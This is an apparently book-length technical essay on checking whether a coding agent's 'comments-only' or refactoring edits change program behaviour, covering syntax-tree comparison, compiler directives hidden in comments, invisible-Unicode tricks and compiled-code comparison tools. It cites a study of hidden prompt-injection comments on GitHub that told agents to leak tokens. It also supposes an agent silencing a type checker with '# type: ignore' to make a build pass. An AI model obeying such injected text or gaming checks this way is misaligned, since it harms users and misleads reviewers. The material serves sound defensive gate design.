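The best-known working example of this check is in Black, a program that reformats Python code. By default, Black runs in a "safe mode" that parses each file before and after formatting and doesn't save the result if the trees differ. Black uses a different, more lenient parser for formatting, so a mistake in that parser doesn't automatically carry over into the check.

Black's style guide, which the sysplant project reproduces as *The Black code style*, lists three cases in which the trees may differ and explains why each is harmless in practice. Black tidies the spacing of docstrings, the strings that document a function, class or file. It adds or removes parentheses in `del` statements, which changes the tree but not the effect. It may also move type comments, an old way of noting a value's type, and the parser can include these comments in the tree.

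Black's *Change Log* lists both incorrect changes that its syntax tree check missed and crashes that the check caused. Before version 24.3.0, released in March 2024, the check missed incorrect changes to some f-strings (strings with embedded expressions) that had become valid in Python 3.12. JelleZijlstra fixed this in *Fix AST safety check false negative*. Version 24.4.0 then fixed unwanted crashes caused by the check. Since version 24.10.0, Black has refused to run on Python 3.12.5, because a memory fault in that Python release can make the check fail.

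Several fixes in 2026 concerned false alarms about `# type: ignore`, a comment that tells type checkers to skip a line. When Black merged two of these comments onto one line, the trees no longer matched. Version 26.10.0 fixed one such case. It also stopped Black from turning form feeds (page-break characters) in docstrings into newlines. A version of the check from around the start of 2025 could not have caught that conversion because, to allow for tidier docstrings, it split them into lines with a Python function that treats both characters as line breaks.

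A larger gap appears if someone uses this comparison on an agent's edits. In the same version, Black's code writes out each tree as text and compares the texts, but when a field contains a list, it writes out only the items that are nodes. Python stores the names in a `global` statement as plain strings, so the comparison skips them:

```python
def reset():
    global total
    total = 0
```

Black's comparison finds no difference if an agent changes `global total` to `global count`, even though the function then no longer resets the program's total. It also misses a default value that moves from one keyword-only argument to another, because it skips the empty entries that show which arguments have no default. These gaps do little harm in Black, since formatting doesn't require such edits. But an agent can make any edit, so a gate should compare every field, as the algorithm above does. A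 reply in the discussion of the 2024 fix also pointed out that the project gives no compatibility guarantees for the comparison function.

### Running time

Black's *The uncompromising code formatter* calls the tree check a safety measure that slows processing, and says the `--fast` option skips it. In August 2021, on a low-end laptop, Black took 0.41 seconds to format one of its own source files without safe mode and 0.99 seconds with it. For a small test file, the times were 13 and 28 milliseconds.

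Most of the extra time probably went to a second formatting pass, which safe mode runs on the output to check that nothing changes further. If that pass takes as long as the first, the tree comparison takes about 0.2 seconds on the larger file and 2 milliseconds on the smaller one. The time grows roughly in proportion to file length, and a gate has to parse only the files that changed. This is negligible compared with the time an agent needs to write the comments.

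### Tools that compare two versions

Black compares a file only with its own output, but Aunt Bertha's *ASTdiff* applies the same idea to any two commits in a Python repository. Without arguments, `astdiff` compares the files on disk with the latest commit. It lists the changed files, parses both versions of each and compares the trees with a short recursive function, which Aunt Bertha invites users to audit. It returns 0 if all the trees match and 1 otherwise, so an automated build can use the result directly.

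A similar tool, python-compare-ast, checks uncommitted changes if there are any and otherwise only the latest commit, so if an agent has made two commits, it does not examine the first. With `astdiff`, the user can name the commit from before the agent started and compare it with the final version.

In many projects, any edit to an approved change cancels the approval, even if the author only adds a code comment that the reviewer suggested. For Go, a project can use `safechange` to compare the approved file with the new one and ask for another review only if the code differs.

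Its documentation gives an example with three short files. The first two differ in a comment and in the grouping and order of their imports, and the tool reports them as equivalent. The third prints "hello!", and the tool reports a difference. None of the three would compile, because Go rejects unused imports, so the tool must be comparing the source without compiling it. The documentation accordingly says only that equivalent files are "expected" to produce the same machine code. Ignoring import order goes beyond plain tree comparison, so it needs its own justification. Before Go 1.21, the language did not fully specify the order in which imported packages run their start-up code, so a program's behavior could in principle depend on the order of its imports.

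A single yes or no for a whole file is of limited use when an agent has edited one function and commented twenty others. *Module Frama_c_kernel.Ast_diff*, part of the Frama-C tools for analyzing C code, gives a separate result for each function. It distinguishes changes to the function's body, to its formal specification and to the functions it calls. The last category matters because a function's behavior can change even when its text doesn't. In the invoice example, such a report would list the function with the altered condition and every function that calls it directly.

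Tree comparison can also show that an agent has changed nothing when it should have. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) examined AIDE, an agent that writes a machine-learning program and tries to improve it step by step. In one session of 30 versions, versions 16 to 19 were functionally identical, as were 20 and 21, and 23 to 29. AIDE still ran each of them, and in a common benchmark, running a single version may take up to nine hours.

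### Why this does not work for refactoring

A refactoring changes the structure of the code, which the syntax tree records. All five edits to `totals` change the tree, so the check rejects the harmless renaming of `_check` along with the new key order. A rejection means that an agent asked to add comments has changed something else, but it is the expected result for a refactoring, whether or not behavior is preserved.

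More elaborate tools match the parts of two different trees. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) describes one that recognizes moved and restructured code. If a programmer replaces an `if` statement and a later `return` with a single conditional expression, the tool can link the old `return` value to its new place. This makes the diff easier to read, but it doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike. When the researchers judged by hand whether a match was correct, they took the program's behavior to be unchanged and considered, among other things, whether the match fitted it.

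Renaming is the refactoring that tree comparison can handle with the least extra work. Before comparing, the checker replaces each local variable with a number, in order of first appearance. In `totals`, the lines

```python
result = {}
for name, _ in orders:
    result[name] = 0
```

become

```python
v1 = {}
for v2, v3 in orders:
    v1[v2] = 0
```

If an agent renames `name` to `customer` throughout the function, both versions produce the same normalized tree and the check accepts the edit, but if the agent misses one use, the trees differ.

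The checker must normalize only names that the code defines. Otherwise it would accept an edit that replaces `min` with `max` everywhere, a consistent renaming that changes what the program does. Even local names are sometimes visible from outside. A caller may write `totals(orders=july)`, so renaming the parameter `orders` would break that call. A Python function can also read its own variable names by calling `locals()`. A cautious checker does not normalize most parameter names, and it rejects renamings in functions that use features like `locals()`.

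Checking a renaming requires a search of the whole repository if other files can use the name, as with `_check`. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* filtered out renamings by following each name through the files modified in the same commit. That was reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but a gate that did the same would miss the typical mistake, in which the agent forgets to modify a file that uses the name. Python programs can also build a name as a string and look it up at runtime, and searching for the name won't reliably find those uses.

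A checker can add further rules, such as ignoring the order of imports, but someone has to justify each rule for the language being checked. In Python, for example, a rule that treats `not a == b` and `a != b` as the same can be wrong, because a class can define the two comparisons separately and they may give different results. No set of simple rewriting rules will turn the nested loops of `totals` into a single pass, so to accept that edit, a checker has to reason about what the loops compute.

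## Comments that programs and tools read

Comparing syntax trees is a safe way to check a comments-only change if nothing but the parser reads the source text, but in most projects something else does. Compilers take settings from comments, development tools read them for exceptions to their rules, and people and coding agents rely on them when deciding what to change next. The check that will catch a harmful edit depends on who or what reads the comment.

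### Compilers and interpreters

In Go, comments that start with `//go:`, with no space after the slashes, are instructions to the compiler and related tools. The directive `//go:embed` copies a file into the compiled program:

```go
package main

import (
	_ "embed"
	"fmt"
)

//go:embed terms.txt
var terms string

func main() { fmt.Println(terms) }
```

If `terms.txt` contains "Payment is due in 30 days.", the program prints that sentence. Suppose an agent tidies the comments and adds one space, giving `// go:embed terms.txt`. Go then treats the line as an ordinary comment, so the program still compiles but prints an empty line. A tree comparison that discards comments finds no difference.

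Go Wiki's *Comments* lists more than two dozen directives. One of them, `//go:build linux`, leaves a file out of builds for other systems, and `//go:build go1.23` makes the compiler apply that version's language rules to the file. Go programs that call C can even contain C code in a comment:

```go
// static int days(void) { return 30; }
import "C"
```

Changing 30 to 14 here changes the program, although every altered character is inside a comment.

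Ruby has a directive that makes strings unchangeable:

```ruby
# frozen_string_literal: true
label = "Invoice"
label << " 42"
puts label
```

With Ruby's default settings, this script prints `Invoice 42` if the first line is absent. If an agent adds the line, the script stops with an error when it tries to extend the string. According to Ruby's *Code Comments*, the directive works only in the first comment section of a file, so moving it below any code turns it off.

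Python reads comments to find a file's encoding, the rule for turning stored bytes into characters. Lemburg and von Löwis (2001), in *PEP 263*, proposed declaring it in a comment such as `# coding: latin-1` on the first or second line. An agent that adds two comment lines at the top of the file therefore disables the declaration. The pattern that Python searches for is also loose enough to match an ordinary sentence:

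```python
# Encoding: latin-1 in the files from the bank
print(len("é"))
```

Without the comment, Python reads this file as UTF-8, the default, and prints 1. With the comment, Python treats the `coding: latin-1` in "Encoding: latin-1" as an encoding declaration, reads the two bytes of `é` as two characters, and prints 2. If the comment began "Encoding: see the manual", Python would look for an encoding named `see` and fail to run the file.

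Tree comparison catches the changed string only if the checker gives `ast.parse` the file's raw bytes. If the checker decodes the file first and passes the text, Python ignores the encoding comment and the two trees match. Other tools have also mishandled encoding comments. In the Python-Dev thread *What does a double coding cookie mean?* (2016), Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, described a file with two encoding comments. The standard interpreter used the first, while the type checker mypy used the second.

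In JavaScript, a comment can delete code. A bundler combines a website's source files and removes code that the site doesn't need. Rolldown's *Dead Code Elimination* explains that the comment `@__PURE__` marks a call as having no side effects, which allows this bundler to remove the call if nothing uses its result. Suppose an agent adds it here:

```javascript
const log = /* @__PURE__ */ openAuditLog();
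```

If no other code uses `log`, Rolldown now removes the call, and the website never opens its audit log. The effect of such comments varies between bundlers. According to the documentation of Lexical, a text-editor library, esbuild applies a related comment, `@__NO_SIDE_EFFECTS__`, only to calls in the same file as the function, and webpack ignores it.

A gate can catch such edits by keeping a list of known directives, extracting them from both versions, and requiring the same text in the same order, attached to the same code. Position matters because `@__PURE__` works only immediately before a call. Since version 1.26, Go's standard library has included a function for parsing directives. One reason for adding it, according to Clements (2025) in *go/ast*, was that even the standard Go tools hardly agree on the details of directive syntax. A gate that uses this function may therefore miss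 a comment that one of those tools acts on.

### Development tools

Some comments leave the program alone but change what a project's checks report:

| Comment | Read by | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| `# type: ignore` | Python type checkers | Hides type errors on that line |
| `# noqa` | Linters, which look for likely mistakes and poor style | Hides warnings about that line |
| `# pragma: no cover` | Coverage.py, which measures how much code the tests run | Leaves that line or block out of the figures |
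| `//go:norace` | Go's race detector | Leaves that function out of the search |
| `//go:generate` | The `go generate` command | Adds a command to run, often to generate more code |

A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same variable at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it. In *Go's hidden #pragmas*, Cheney gives a short program in which five concurrent calls increment one shared counter. The race detector doesn't report the race because the comment `//go:norace` is above the function. Cheney sees little reason to use the directive, since the detector has no known false positives.

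An agent asked to get a failing build to pass can add `# type: ignore` to the offending line and truthfully report that it changed only comments. The program behaves as before and still has the fault that the type checker found, but the type checker no longer reports it. For comments like this, the behavior to compare is the output of the project's checks.

By default, tree comparison misses all these edits. Python's parser can include `# type: ignore` comments in the tree, but it stores each one's line number, so a harmless new comment higher up causes a false alarm. A better rule compares the suppressions separately, matches them by the code they apply to, and rejects any that are new, missing or broader than before. If an agent needs a new suppression, it can ask for one in a separate change.

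Comments can also determine which libraries a script runs with. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Inline script metadata* defines a block of comments that lists a script's requirements, such as `requests<3`, which means any version of the `requests` library below 3. Python ignores this block, but the tool uv reads it and installs the listed libraries before running the script (the-gigi, 2026, *PEP Talk #1*). If an agent removes `<3` while tidying, the script may later run with an incompatible version of the library.

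### Docstrings and code that reads its own source

Python stores docstrings as strings that a program can read while it runs, although people often think of them as comments. Many command-line programs print their docstrings as help text. Python's `doctest` module runs the examples in docstrings as tests, so rewriting an example changes a test. The docopt library derives a program's command-line options from its docstring, so an agent that rewords the help text can accidentally remove an option.

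In some agent frameworks, a function's docstring becomes the description that a language model reads before it decides whether to call the function:

```python
@tool
def send_reminder(customer):
    """Email a payment reminder. Use only after the due date."""
```

If a coding agent shortens the tool's description to "Email a payment reminder.", the model that uses the tool may start emailing customers whose payments are not late.

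Tree comparison catches every docstring edit unless it makes an exception, as Black does for docstring spacing. However, users who ask for better comments often want better docstrings too, so a gate that rejects every docstring edit is a nuisance. The gate can instead replace each docstring with a placeholder in both trees, compare the rest, and report "comments and docstrings only" as a separate result. Whether to accept that result depends on how the project uses docstrings. A search for `__doc__` and `doctest` finds the direct uses, but a framework may read docstrings without either word appearing in the project's own code.

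A few programs read their own source. Python's `inspect.getsource` returns the text of a function, including its comments. A caching tool may store a fingerprint of that text and recompute a slow result whenever the text changes, so a new comment can trigger an hour of computing. Tree comparison does not detect this. A gate can search for `inspect.getsource` and for code that opens its own file, but it may miss a call made inside a library.

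### Line numbers

An added comment also shifts the line numbers that programs store to report where an assertion failed or to print a stack trace (the list of calls that led to an error). In C, a programmer can insert the current line number anywhere in the code by writing `__LINE__`.

Microsoft's *The case of the mysterious changes to integers* (2026) describes a cleanup that should have left a compiled driver unchanged, but in four functions a single number dropped by one, for example from 1579 to 1578. The cleanup had deleted an unneeded line near the top of a file, and a macro further down passed `__LINE__`, the current line number, to a function. One of the four functions was in a file that nobody had edited, but it changed too because the compiler had copied code into it from the edited file.

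In August 2026, Hal Murray, a developer of the time-synchronization software NTPsec, was reviewing large patches that mostly changed tabs and comments. Murray (2026) reported in *Reproducable builds* that adding a single comment changed the compiled program's checksum, a short value computed from all its bytes. Miller (2026) replied under the same title that a comment shifts the line numbers in the debugging information. One of the patches also changed a constant in each of two program instructions, from 3896 to 3910 and from 2372 to 2381. These were probably line numbers too, but Murray never found the cause.

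Shifts in line numbers usually affect only the text of error reports. By Hyrum's law, somebody will still depend on those numbers. For instance, a monitoring service that groups errors by file and line may treat an old fault as a new one. Tree comparison ignores positions, so a gate that uses it should report that it did not compare line numbers. Projects that need identical builds can also remove the numbers. In coreboot, a computer firmware project, a change submitted by Pons replaces the line number in every assertion with 404 for one kind of build.

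### People and other agents

Comparing two versions of a program cannot establish that a comment is true. If an agent falsely writes "balance is never zero here" above the invoice condition, the program stays the same, but the next programmer may remove a check that the program needs. Existing comments can also become false when the code changes, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding (2025)* found that agents often failed to update comments and documentation to match their code changes.

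A comment can also make code look different from what the compiler reads. To support languages that run from right to left, such as Hebrew and Arabic, Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has invisible control characters that change the direction in which text appears. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson used them to write programs whose displayed logic differs from their real logic. Compilers reject these characters in most places but accept them in comments and strings. In a Python example, the word `return` appears to be part of a docstring, but in the stored order it comes after the docstring's end, so Python executes it. The function should take 50 from an account that holds 100, but it returns early and the balance stays at 100. The attack worked in all twelve languages Boucher and Anderson tried.

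Tree comparison catches an agent's edit of this kind, because the parser reads the stored order and finds a new `return`. It misses the reverse trick, in which a comment looks like code. Suppose an agent adds the first line below, where `<U+2028>` stands for an invisible character called the line separator:

```c
// Skip paid invoices.<U+2028>if (balance <= 0) return;
send_invoice(customer);
```

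Many editors display the `if` on a line of its own. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) points out that C does not treat this character as a line ending, so the compiler reads the whole first line as a comment. The tree is unchanged and the edit passes as "comments only", but a reviewer sees a check that the compiler ignores.

The simplest defense that Boucher and Anderson propose is to ban direction controls in source code. They prefer to ban only those that lack a matching end character, so that people who need the controls in comments can still use them, since the others can't affect the display of anything outside the comment. This milder rule is too weak for a gate that checks comments, because properly closed controls can still display `/*` as `*/`, so the rest of a comment looks like code. Leroy and Davis reject bans altogether, because ordinary Hebrew letters can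 reorder a line without any control characters. They recommend that editors display code according to its structure.

Better editors are the right long-term remedy, but whoever writes a gate can't choose which editor each reviewer uses. A few lines of script can ban all direction controls and unusual line separators without affecting most projects, though those with Hebrew or Arabic comments will need exceptions. The ban should also cover other invisible characters. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious packages using invisible Unicode found in 151 GitHub repos* reports on attackers who hid whole programs in such characters in March 2026. One character in the ranges they used is also part of many emoji, so this rule will reject some harmless comments that contain emoji.

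Finally, a later agent may take a comment as an instruction. A note such as "TODO: bill customers with a zero balance too" could lead it to make the change that the user in the invoice example didn't want. Elsewhere on GitHub, attackers plant instructions for agents deliberately. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and discussion comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, one of which told a project's agent to expose an access token. They then replayed the attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none succeeded once the researchers had removed the hidden comments.

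The count doesn't include source files, so it gives no rate for comments in code. Removing comments is a poor defense for a coding agent, which needs them to understand the code. A gate can at least show a reviewer the full text of every new comment, with invisible characters made visible.

### Whether a list of directives can be complete

No list can cover every directive, because anyone can write a tool that reads comments. The Python Packaging User Guide's format includes a section that any tool may use for its own settings. Go's list of directives also changes often. Cheney quotes Rob Pike, one of the language's designers, who objected to a proposed directive, citing the "continued proliferation of magic comments".

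One approach is to list only the comments that the project's own tools read. The build files name the compiler, linters, type checker and code generators, and each tool's documentation describes the comments it reads. This works well for an application that one team builds and runs. It works less well for a published library, because its developers don't know which bundler their users run or whether it honors `@__PURE__`. The list also goes out of date when a tool gets an update or a programmer installs a new editor plugin.

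A stricter gate treats any unfamiliar comment as a possible directive. It accepts a new comment only if the comment looks like plain prose: a space after the comment marker, then words, with no `@`, no `///` and no word followed directly by a colon or an equals sign. It also refuses edits to existing comments that don't fit this pattern. An unknown directive usually causes a false alarm rather than a wrong pass. This rule blocks the "Encoding: latin-1" comment and the addition of every directive in the table above except `# noqa`, which has to be on the list because it looks like a word. It also blocks "Note: amounts are in cents", but an agent can easily rephrase that.

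### A definition of a comments-only change

The earlier definition, an edit that changes comments and no other text, is too loose for a gate. A stricter one names the language version and the tools that read the project's source, including its compiler. A change is comments-only with respect to them if it meets four conditions:

1. It edits existing files and does not add, delete or rename any.
2. When the checker decodes both versions as the compiler does, their tokens outside comments are the same, including all line breaks and indentation that have meaning in the language. Docstrings count as tokens.
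3. Each named tool finds the same instructions in the comments of both versions, and they apply to the same code.
4. No new or altered comment contains direction controls, other invisible characters, or line separators that the compiler does not treat as line breaks.

The first condition is necessary because even a file that contains only comments can affect a program. In Python, a new file called `random.py` can hide the standard module of the same name. If a change meets all four conditions, the program and the named tools behave as before, except where something uses line numbers, column positions or the source text itself.

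## Comparing compiled code

A check that compares syntax trees rejects almost every refactoring. A compiler discards much of the structure that a syntax tree records, so two differently written functions may compile to the same machine instructions. A gate can therefore build both versions and compare the resulting instructions and data.

The processor executes only the compiled instructions, so if both versions compile to the same instructions and data, and run with the same libraries, settings and inputs, they behave the same and take the same time. This holds even if the compiler has a fault, since identical output contains identical faults. The check also covers macros and any comments that affect compilation. In the `//go:embed` example, the edited program lacks the text of `terms.txt`, so the comparison fails.

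A passing result applies to one compiler, one set of build options and one type of processor. It doesn't cover comments that only other tools read, such as `# type: ignore`, or programs that read their own source while running.

### The Linux kernel's objdiff script

The Linux kernel includes a script for this check, *objdiff* (Cooper, 2014). Jason Cooper was adding two cryptography drivers, Skein and Threefish, to the part of the kernel where new drivers wait for cleanup. Some of the cleanup commits changed over 90% of the lines. As Cooper explained in *scripts*, the message that accompanied the script, the project needed an automatic way to confirm that such commits had not changed the code by accident. The check works as follows:

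1. The user builds the old commit and runs `objdiff record` on the object files, which hold the compiled code of one source file each.
2. The script copies each object file without its debug information and without three sections that hold build notes, the compiler's name and a table of the places where the kernel can report a bug.
3. It disassembles the copy, turning the instructions back into readable text, and prints the data in the same way.
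4. It deletes the address at the start of each line, so that one longer instruction doesn't make every later line look different, and saves the text under the commit's identifier.
5. The user builds the new commit and records it in the same way.
6. `objdiff diff` compares the two sets of text files and returns 0 if they match.

Cooper recommends combining the script with `git rebase`, which can replay commits one at a time, so that the script checks each one separately. An early version of the script kept the debug information and the bug table, so shifted line numbers caused false alarms. In a later *scripts* message, Boyd removed both and warned that other processors might need more exceptions.

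objdiff can miss a change in which function the code calls. When code calls a function in another file, the compiler doesn't know the function's address. It leaves the address blank and records the function's name in a list of relocations, which the linker uses when it joins the files into one program. objdiff does not print this list. On a 64-bit PC, if an agent changes `send_invoice(customer)` to `send_reminder(customer)` and both functions are in another file, the disassembled text stays the same and the edit passes. Adding the option `-r` to the disassembly command prints the relocations, so the comparison detects the change.

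### Tracing a difference to its source line

Kees Cook (2022), in *finding binary differences*, describes a similar method for a long-running kernel cleanup. C programmers used to end a structure of variable length with a one-element array and reserve extra memory for the remaining elements. The cleanup replaces `data[1]` with the modern form `data[]`. Cook's example, slightly shortened, is:

```c
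struct foo {
    unsigned long flags;
    u32 length;
    u32 data[1];
};

size_t bytes = sizeof(*instance) + sizeof(u32) * (count - 1);
```

A `u32` takes four bytes. On a 32-bit machine, the structure takes 12 bytes, including one element, so the last line adds room for `count - 1` more. For three elements, it reserves 12 + 8 = 20 bytes. If a programmer changes only the declaration to `data[]`, the structure shrinks to 8 bytes, and the unchanged last line reserves 8 + 8 = 16. Three elements still need 20, so the program can write past the end of the memory it reserved. In real code, the calculation may be far from the declaration and much harder to recognize.

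To catch such mistakes, Cook gives the build a fixed date, user name, computer name and version number. He turns off options that change the code's layout, such as coverage measurement and memory-error detectors, but keeps debug information. He builds one directory of drivers, saves the object files, applies the change, builds again, and compares the two sets with diffoscope, a tool that shows in detail how files differ. If it finds no differences, the check is finished.

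The comparison usually shows some differences caused by shifted line numbers, so Cook then disassembles only the code, without line numbers, and compares the text. In one case, an instruction wrote to offset `0x7f8`, eight bytes before the old version's `0x800`. Because the build included debug information, Cook could print the source line beside each instruction and trace the difference to line 329 of a driver file. He repeats the process until no differences remain.

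Cook's second comparison prints relocations but covers only the main code section, so it would miss a changed number in a table of prices, which objdiff would find. A gate should compare code, data and relocations.

The kernel also has a helper, `struct_size`, that calculates the size and guards against overflow. Its extra checks can change the compiled code, so Cook suggests adding it in a separate change from the new array declaration. The same advice applies to agents, because a gate can check a pure cleanup by itself if the cleanup has its own commit.

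### Preparing the build

Gary Miller used a small Python program to convert tabs and comments across NTPsec, and one resulting patch was 6,323 lines long. The commit message for Miller's (2026) change to *attic/aes-siv-timing.c* reads "No functional changes". In the NTPsec exchange of August 2026, Hal Murray wanted to check such claims without reading every line. Adding a comment changed the build's checksum. Two builds of the same source had the same checksum, so the comment alone had caused the change.

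Miller suggested that Murray compare the programs without their debug information. James Browning advised Murray to use the same build date and directory every time and to turn off debug information. The table lists what a gate has to control.

| Data that can differ | Where it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | Debug information, `__LINE__` | Strip the debug information and examine any other changed constants |
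| Time of the build | Version messages, `__DATE__` | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which many build tools use in place of the clock |
| User and computer names | Version messages | Set fixed names |
| File paths | Debug information, `__FILE__` | Build both versions in the same directory |

Using a fixed path when compiling is safer than replacing the path afterwards. Wielaard (2026), in *Reproducible builds vs debugedit vs relative debug paths*, quotes a warning about debugedit, a tool that overwrites paths in compiled files. The tool doesn't change the order of a string table, which can still depend on the original path.

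Murray compared the disassembled programs and found that all twenty merge requests passed, although one puzzled him. Its first patch changed the constants in two instructions, and its second patch, of 565 lines, changed them back. Murray applied smaller and smaller parts of the second patch until he isolated an edit that changed one constant from 3909 to 3910. A difference of one is consistent with a shifted line number, and the edit was short enough to check by eye.

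A gate should not accept a leftover difference of this kind just because an agent offers an explanation for it. The developer who found the changed numbers in the compiled driver asked a language model about them. According to Microsoft, the model's answer wrongly attributed them to data for a security feature. The deleted line caused the difference, and leaving a blank line in its place would have kept the compiled code identical.

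Before comparing two versions, the gate should build the old one twice. If those builds differ, later differences may not come from the agent's edit. In *Catching up* (2026), an earlier NTPsec discussion, a developer reported that the macOS build was not reproducible and that 166 lines of 16 bytes each differed in a rough comparison. Another developer had added a compiler option and noticed that the program's length stayed the same. Length is a poor test because changing `balance > 0` to `balance >= 0` typically replaces one jump instruction with another of equal length.

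Much of this preparation is becoming routine. In May 2026, the Linux distribution Debian began to block new packages that cannot be rebuilt identically, and existing packages that lose this property, though it allows exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). A gate for a Debian package can reuse the build settings that its maintainers already need to meet this rule.

### Python and Java bytecode

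Python and Java compile source code to bytecode, instructions for an interpreter or virtual machine. Python usually stores bytecode in `.pyc` files, which by default also record the source file's size and modification time, so adding a comment to the source changes the `.pyc` file. Even without that record, identical files are hard to get. Li concluded that the only way to get closer to identical software packages was to leave the bytecode out.

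A gate can avoid these files by compiling both versions in memory. It then compares the instructions, constants and names of the module and of every function inside it, ignoring file paths and line numbers. This check accepts a few edits that tree comparison rejects. For example, Python calculates `60 * 60` during compilation, so an agent can replace it with `3600` without changing the instruction. But Python's compiler does little optimization, and most refactorings still change the bytecode.

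*DALEQ* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2025) presents a tool that compares compiled Java classes and explains its verdicts. Dietrich and Hassanshahi used it on a related problem, checking whether open-source libraries that Oracle and Google rebuild from source match the developers' originals. The tool turns each class into database records, one per instruction or property, and leaves out line numbers. It then applies rules that give equivalent instruction patterns the same form, and compares the results as text.

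One rule covers the null checks that compilers insert. Older compilers call `getClass` and newer ones call `requireNonNull`. The two calls return different objects, so swapping them could change a program's behavior. The rule therefore applies only if the neighboring instructions copy the value beforehand and discard the call's result. The tool labels such rules "sound". It labels others "soundy", meaning that the difference could affect a program only if it inspects its own classes at runtime. Users can turn off the soundy rules.

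Among 265,690 pairs of classes, 1.6% of Oracle's and 25.7% of Google's differed from the originals in at least one byte. The table shows how many of the differing pairs each method classified as equivalent.

| Method | Oracle's rebuilds (2,158 pairs) | Google's rebuilds (33,470 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Text from Java's standard disassembler, `javap` | 45.2% | 35.1% |
| jnorm, an earlier tool | 65.1% | 80.9% |
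| DALEQ | 85.9% | 90.8% |

A gate that builds both versions with the same compiler needs fewer of these rules, since many of them compensate for differences between compilers. The study's finding about `javap` is more relevant to such a gate. With the options the study used, `javap` doesn't print annotations, and the annotations had changed in 45 of the 49 pairs that `javap` matched but DALEQ did not. Web frameworks use annotations to decide which functions outsiders can call. The `javap` output also omits the value of a constant that its own class never uses, although other classes may use it. DALEQ compares annotations and these constant values, but Dietrich and Hassanshahi have no formal proof that its rules are sound.

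### Harmless edits that compile differently

Whether refactored code compiles to the same instructions depends on the optimizer. If an agent moves three lines of C into a new helper function, the compiler may copy them back into the caller and produce the same instructions as before. If the helper is too long, the compiler keeps it as a separate function and the comparison fails. A small edit can also change whether the compiler copies some other function into its caller, and the report then shows changes in code that nobody edited.

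Stronger optimization removes more harmless differences but makes the remaining ones harder to trace. Renaming a function also causes a false alarm, even if all the instructions are the same, because objdiff's text includes function names. None of the five edits to `totals` would pass a strict comparison of Python bytecode.

As with tree comparison, a failure is therefore strong evidence against a claim that the change is "comments only", provided the gate has controlled for line numbers and build data. It is only weak evidence against a claim that the change is "refactoring".

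### Code that the build leaves out

Comparing compiled code can also miss real changes, because a build contains only the code for one processor and one selection of options. In Cook's array example, `flags` takes eight bytes on a 64-bit machine, and the compiler pads the structure to a multiple of eight. The structure takes 16 bytes with either declaration, so the size calculation compiles to the same instructions. A comparison on an ordinary PC would pass the incomplete edit, which causes a memory error on 32-bit machines, and reject the complete edit, which harmlessly reserves four more bytes than before.

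The Linux kernel has over 15,000 configuration options. *Maximizing Patch Coverage for Testing of Highly-Configurable Software without Exploding Build Times* (Yıldıran, Oh and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a change different builds include, using a sample of 507 kernel patches. Builds with the default options included 21.7% of a patch's changed lines on average. Turning on as many options as possible raised this to 88.5%, but lengthened a build from about 20 minutes to about four hours on a typical workstation. The paper's tool, krepair, starts from an existing selection of options and uses a theorem prover to find a few changes that bring the patched lines into the build. With krepair, builds included 98.5% of the changed lines and took close to the same time as default builds.

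A gate can also test whether the changed lines reach the compiler. *JMake* (Lawall and Muller, 2017) inserts a unique marker at each changed place in a temporary copy of the source, runs the preprocessor, and searches its output for the markers. If a marker is missing, that change did not reach the compiler. *JMake* then compiles the unmarked source file to check that it builds.

In a test on roughly 11,000 patches, JMake compiled the code for several types of processor where necessary. It confirmed that all changed lines reached the compiler for 85% of the patches, and 82% of the runs took 30 seconds or less. In about 3% of the modified C files, the first successful compilation skipped some of the changed lines. The causes found in 21 of these files included options that the build had not selected, options that nothing in the kernel ever sets, and macros that no code used.

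Smaller projects have the same problem. The NTPsec commit labeled "No functional changes" edits a separate program that times encryption routines, so comparing the main program, `ntpd`, cannot reveal a mistake in that edit. Python's `-O` option removes `assert` statements, so comparing the resulting bytecode would miss an altered assertion. If a changed line is missing from every build, the gate should report it as not compared.

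### DiffKemp

Most compilers translate a program in several steps, with intermediate code between them that is simpler than source code but keeps more information than machine instructions. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents ported a C compiler to the language Lean. The old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code at nine stages for all 18,807 test programs compiled with optimization. Comparing the compiled programs' output would have been weaker evidence, because a badly ported optimization can still produce a correct program.

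DiffKemp compares two versions of a C program in LLVM's intermediate code and accepts certain differences. Malík and Vojnar describe the tool in *Automatically Checking Semantic Equivalence between Versions of Large-Scale C Projects*. They developed it mainly for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial distribution whose kernel has a list of functions that must behave the same across minor releases.

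DiffKemp first simplifies both versions, for instance by removing code that can never run. It pairs the parameters of the two functions by position and global variables by name. Then it goes through both functions in parallel, one instruction at a time. Each pair of instructions must perform the same operation on matching values, and their results become a new matching pair. When it reaches a call, it compares the called functions too.

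Suppose an agent reverses a condition:

```c
/* old */
if (balance > 0) send_invoice(customer);
else close_account(customer);

/* new */
if (balance <= 0) close_account(customer);
else send_invoice(customer);
```

DiffKemp recognizes that the two comparisons are exact opposites, so it swaps the branches of one version, finds the same calls, and accepts the edit. If the agent had written `balance < 0`, the comparisons would not be exact opposites, and DiffKemp would report a difference.

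Five other patterns work in a similar way. They let DiffKemp accept code moved into a function, code moved within a function past code that does not depend on it, new positions for structure fields, new values for enumeration constants, and new line numbers in kernel warnings. With these patterns, DiffKemp covers 24 of the 29 entries in a published list of C refactorings.

Malík and Vojnar used DiffKemp to compare five pairs of Red Hat kernel releases. Of 3,298 listed functions, counting each pair separately, DiffKemp classified 77% as equal and 20% as different, and was inconclusive on 2%. Each comparison took 7 to 14 minutes on a four-core machine, not counting compilation. They spent a few hours per pair inspecting the reported differences by hand, and found at most a handful of false alarms per pair. On eight pairs of versions of musl, a C standard library, DiffKemp raised false alarms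 on 29 of 889 harmless differences and missed none of the 611 that changed behavior.

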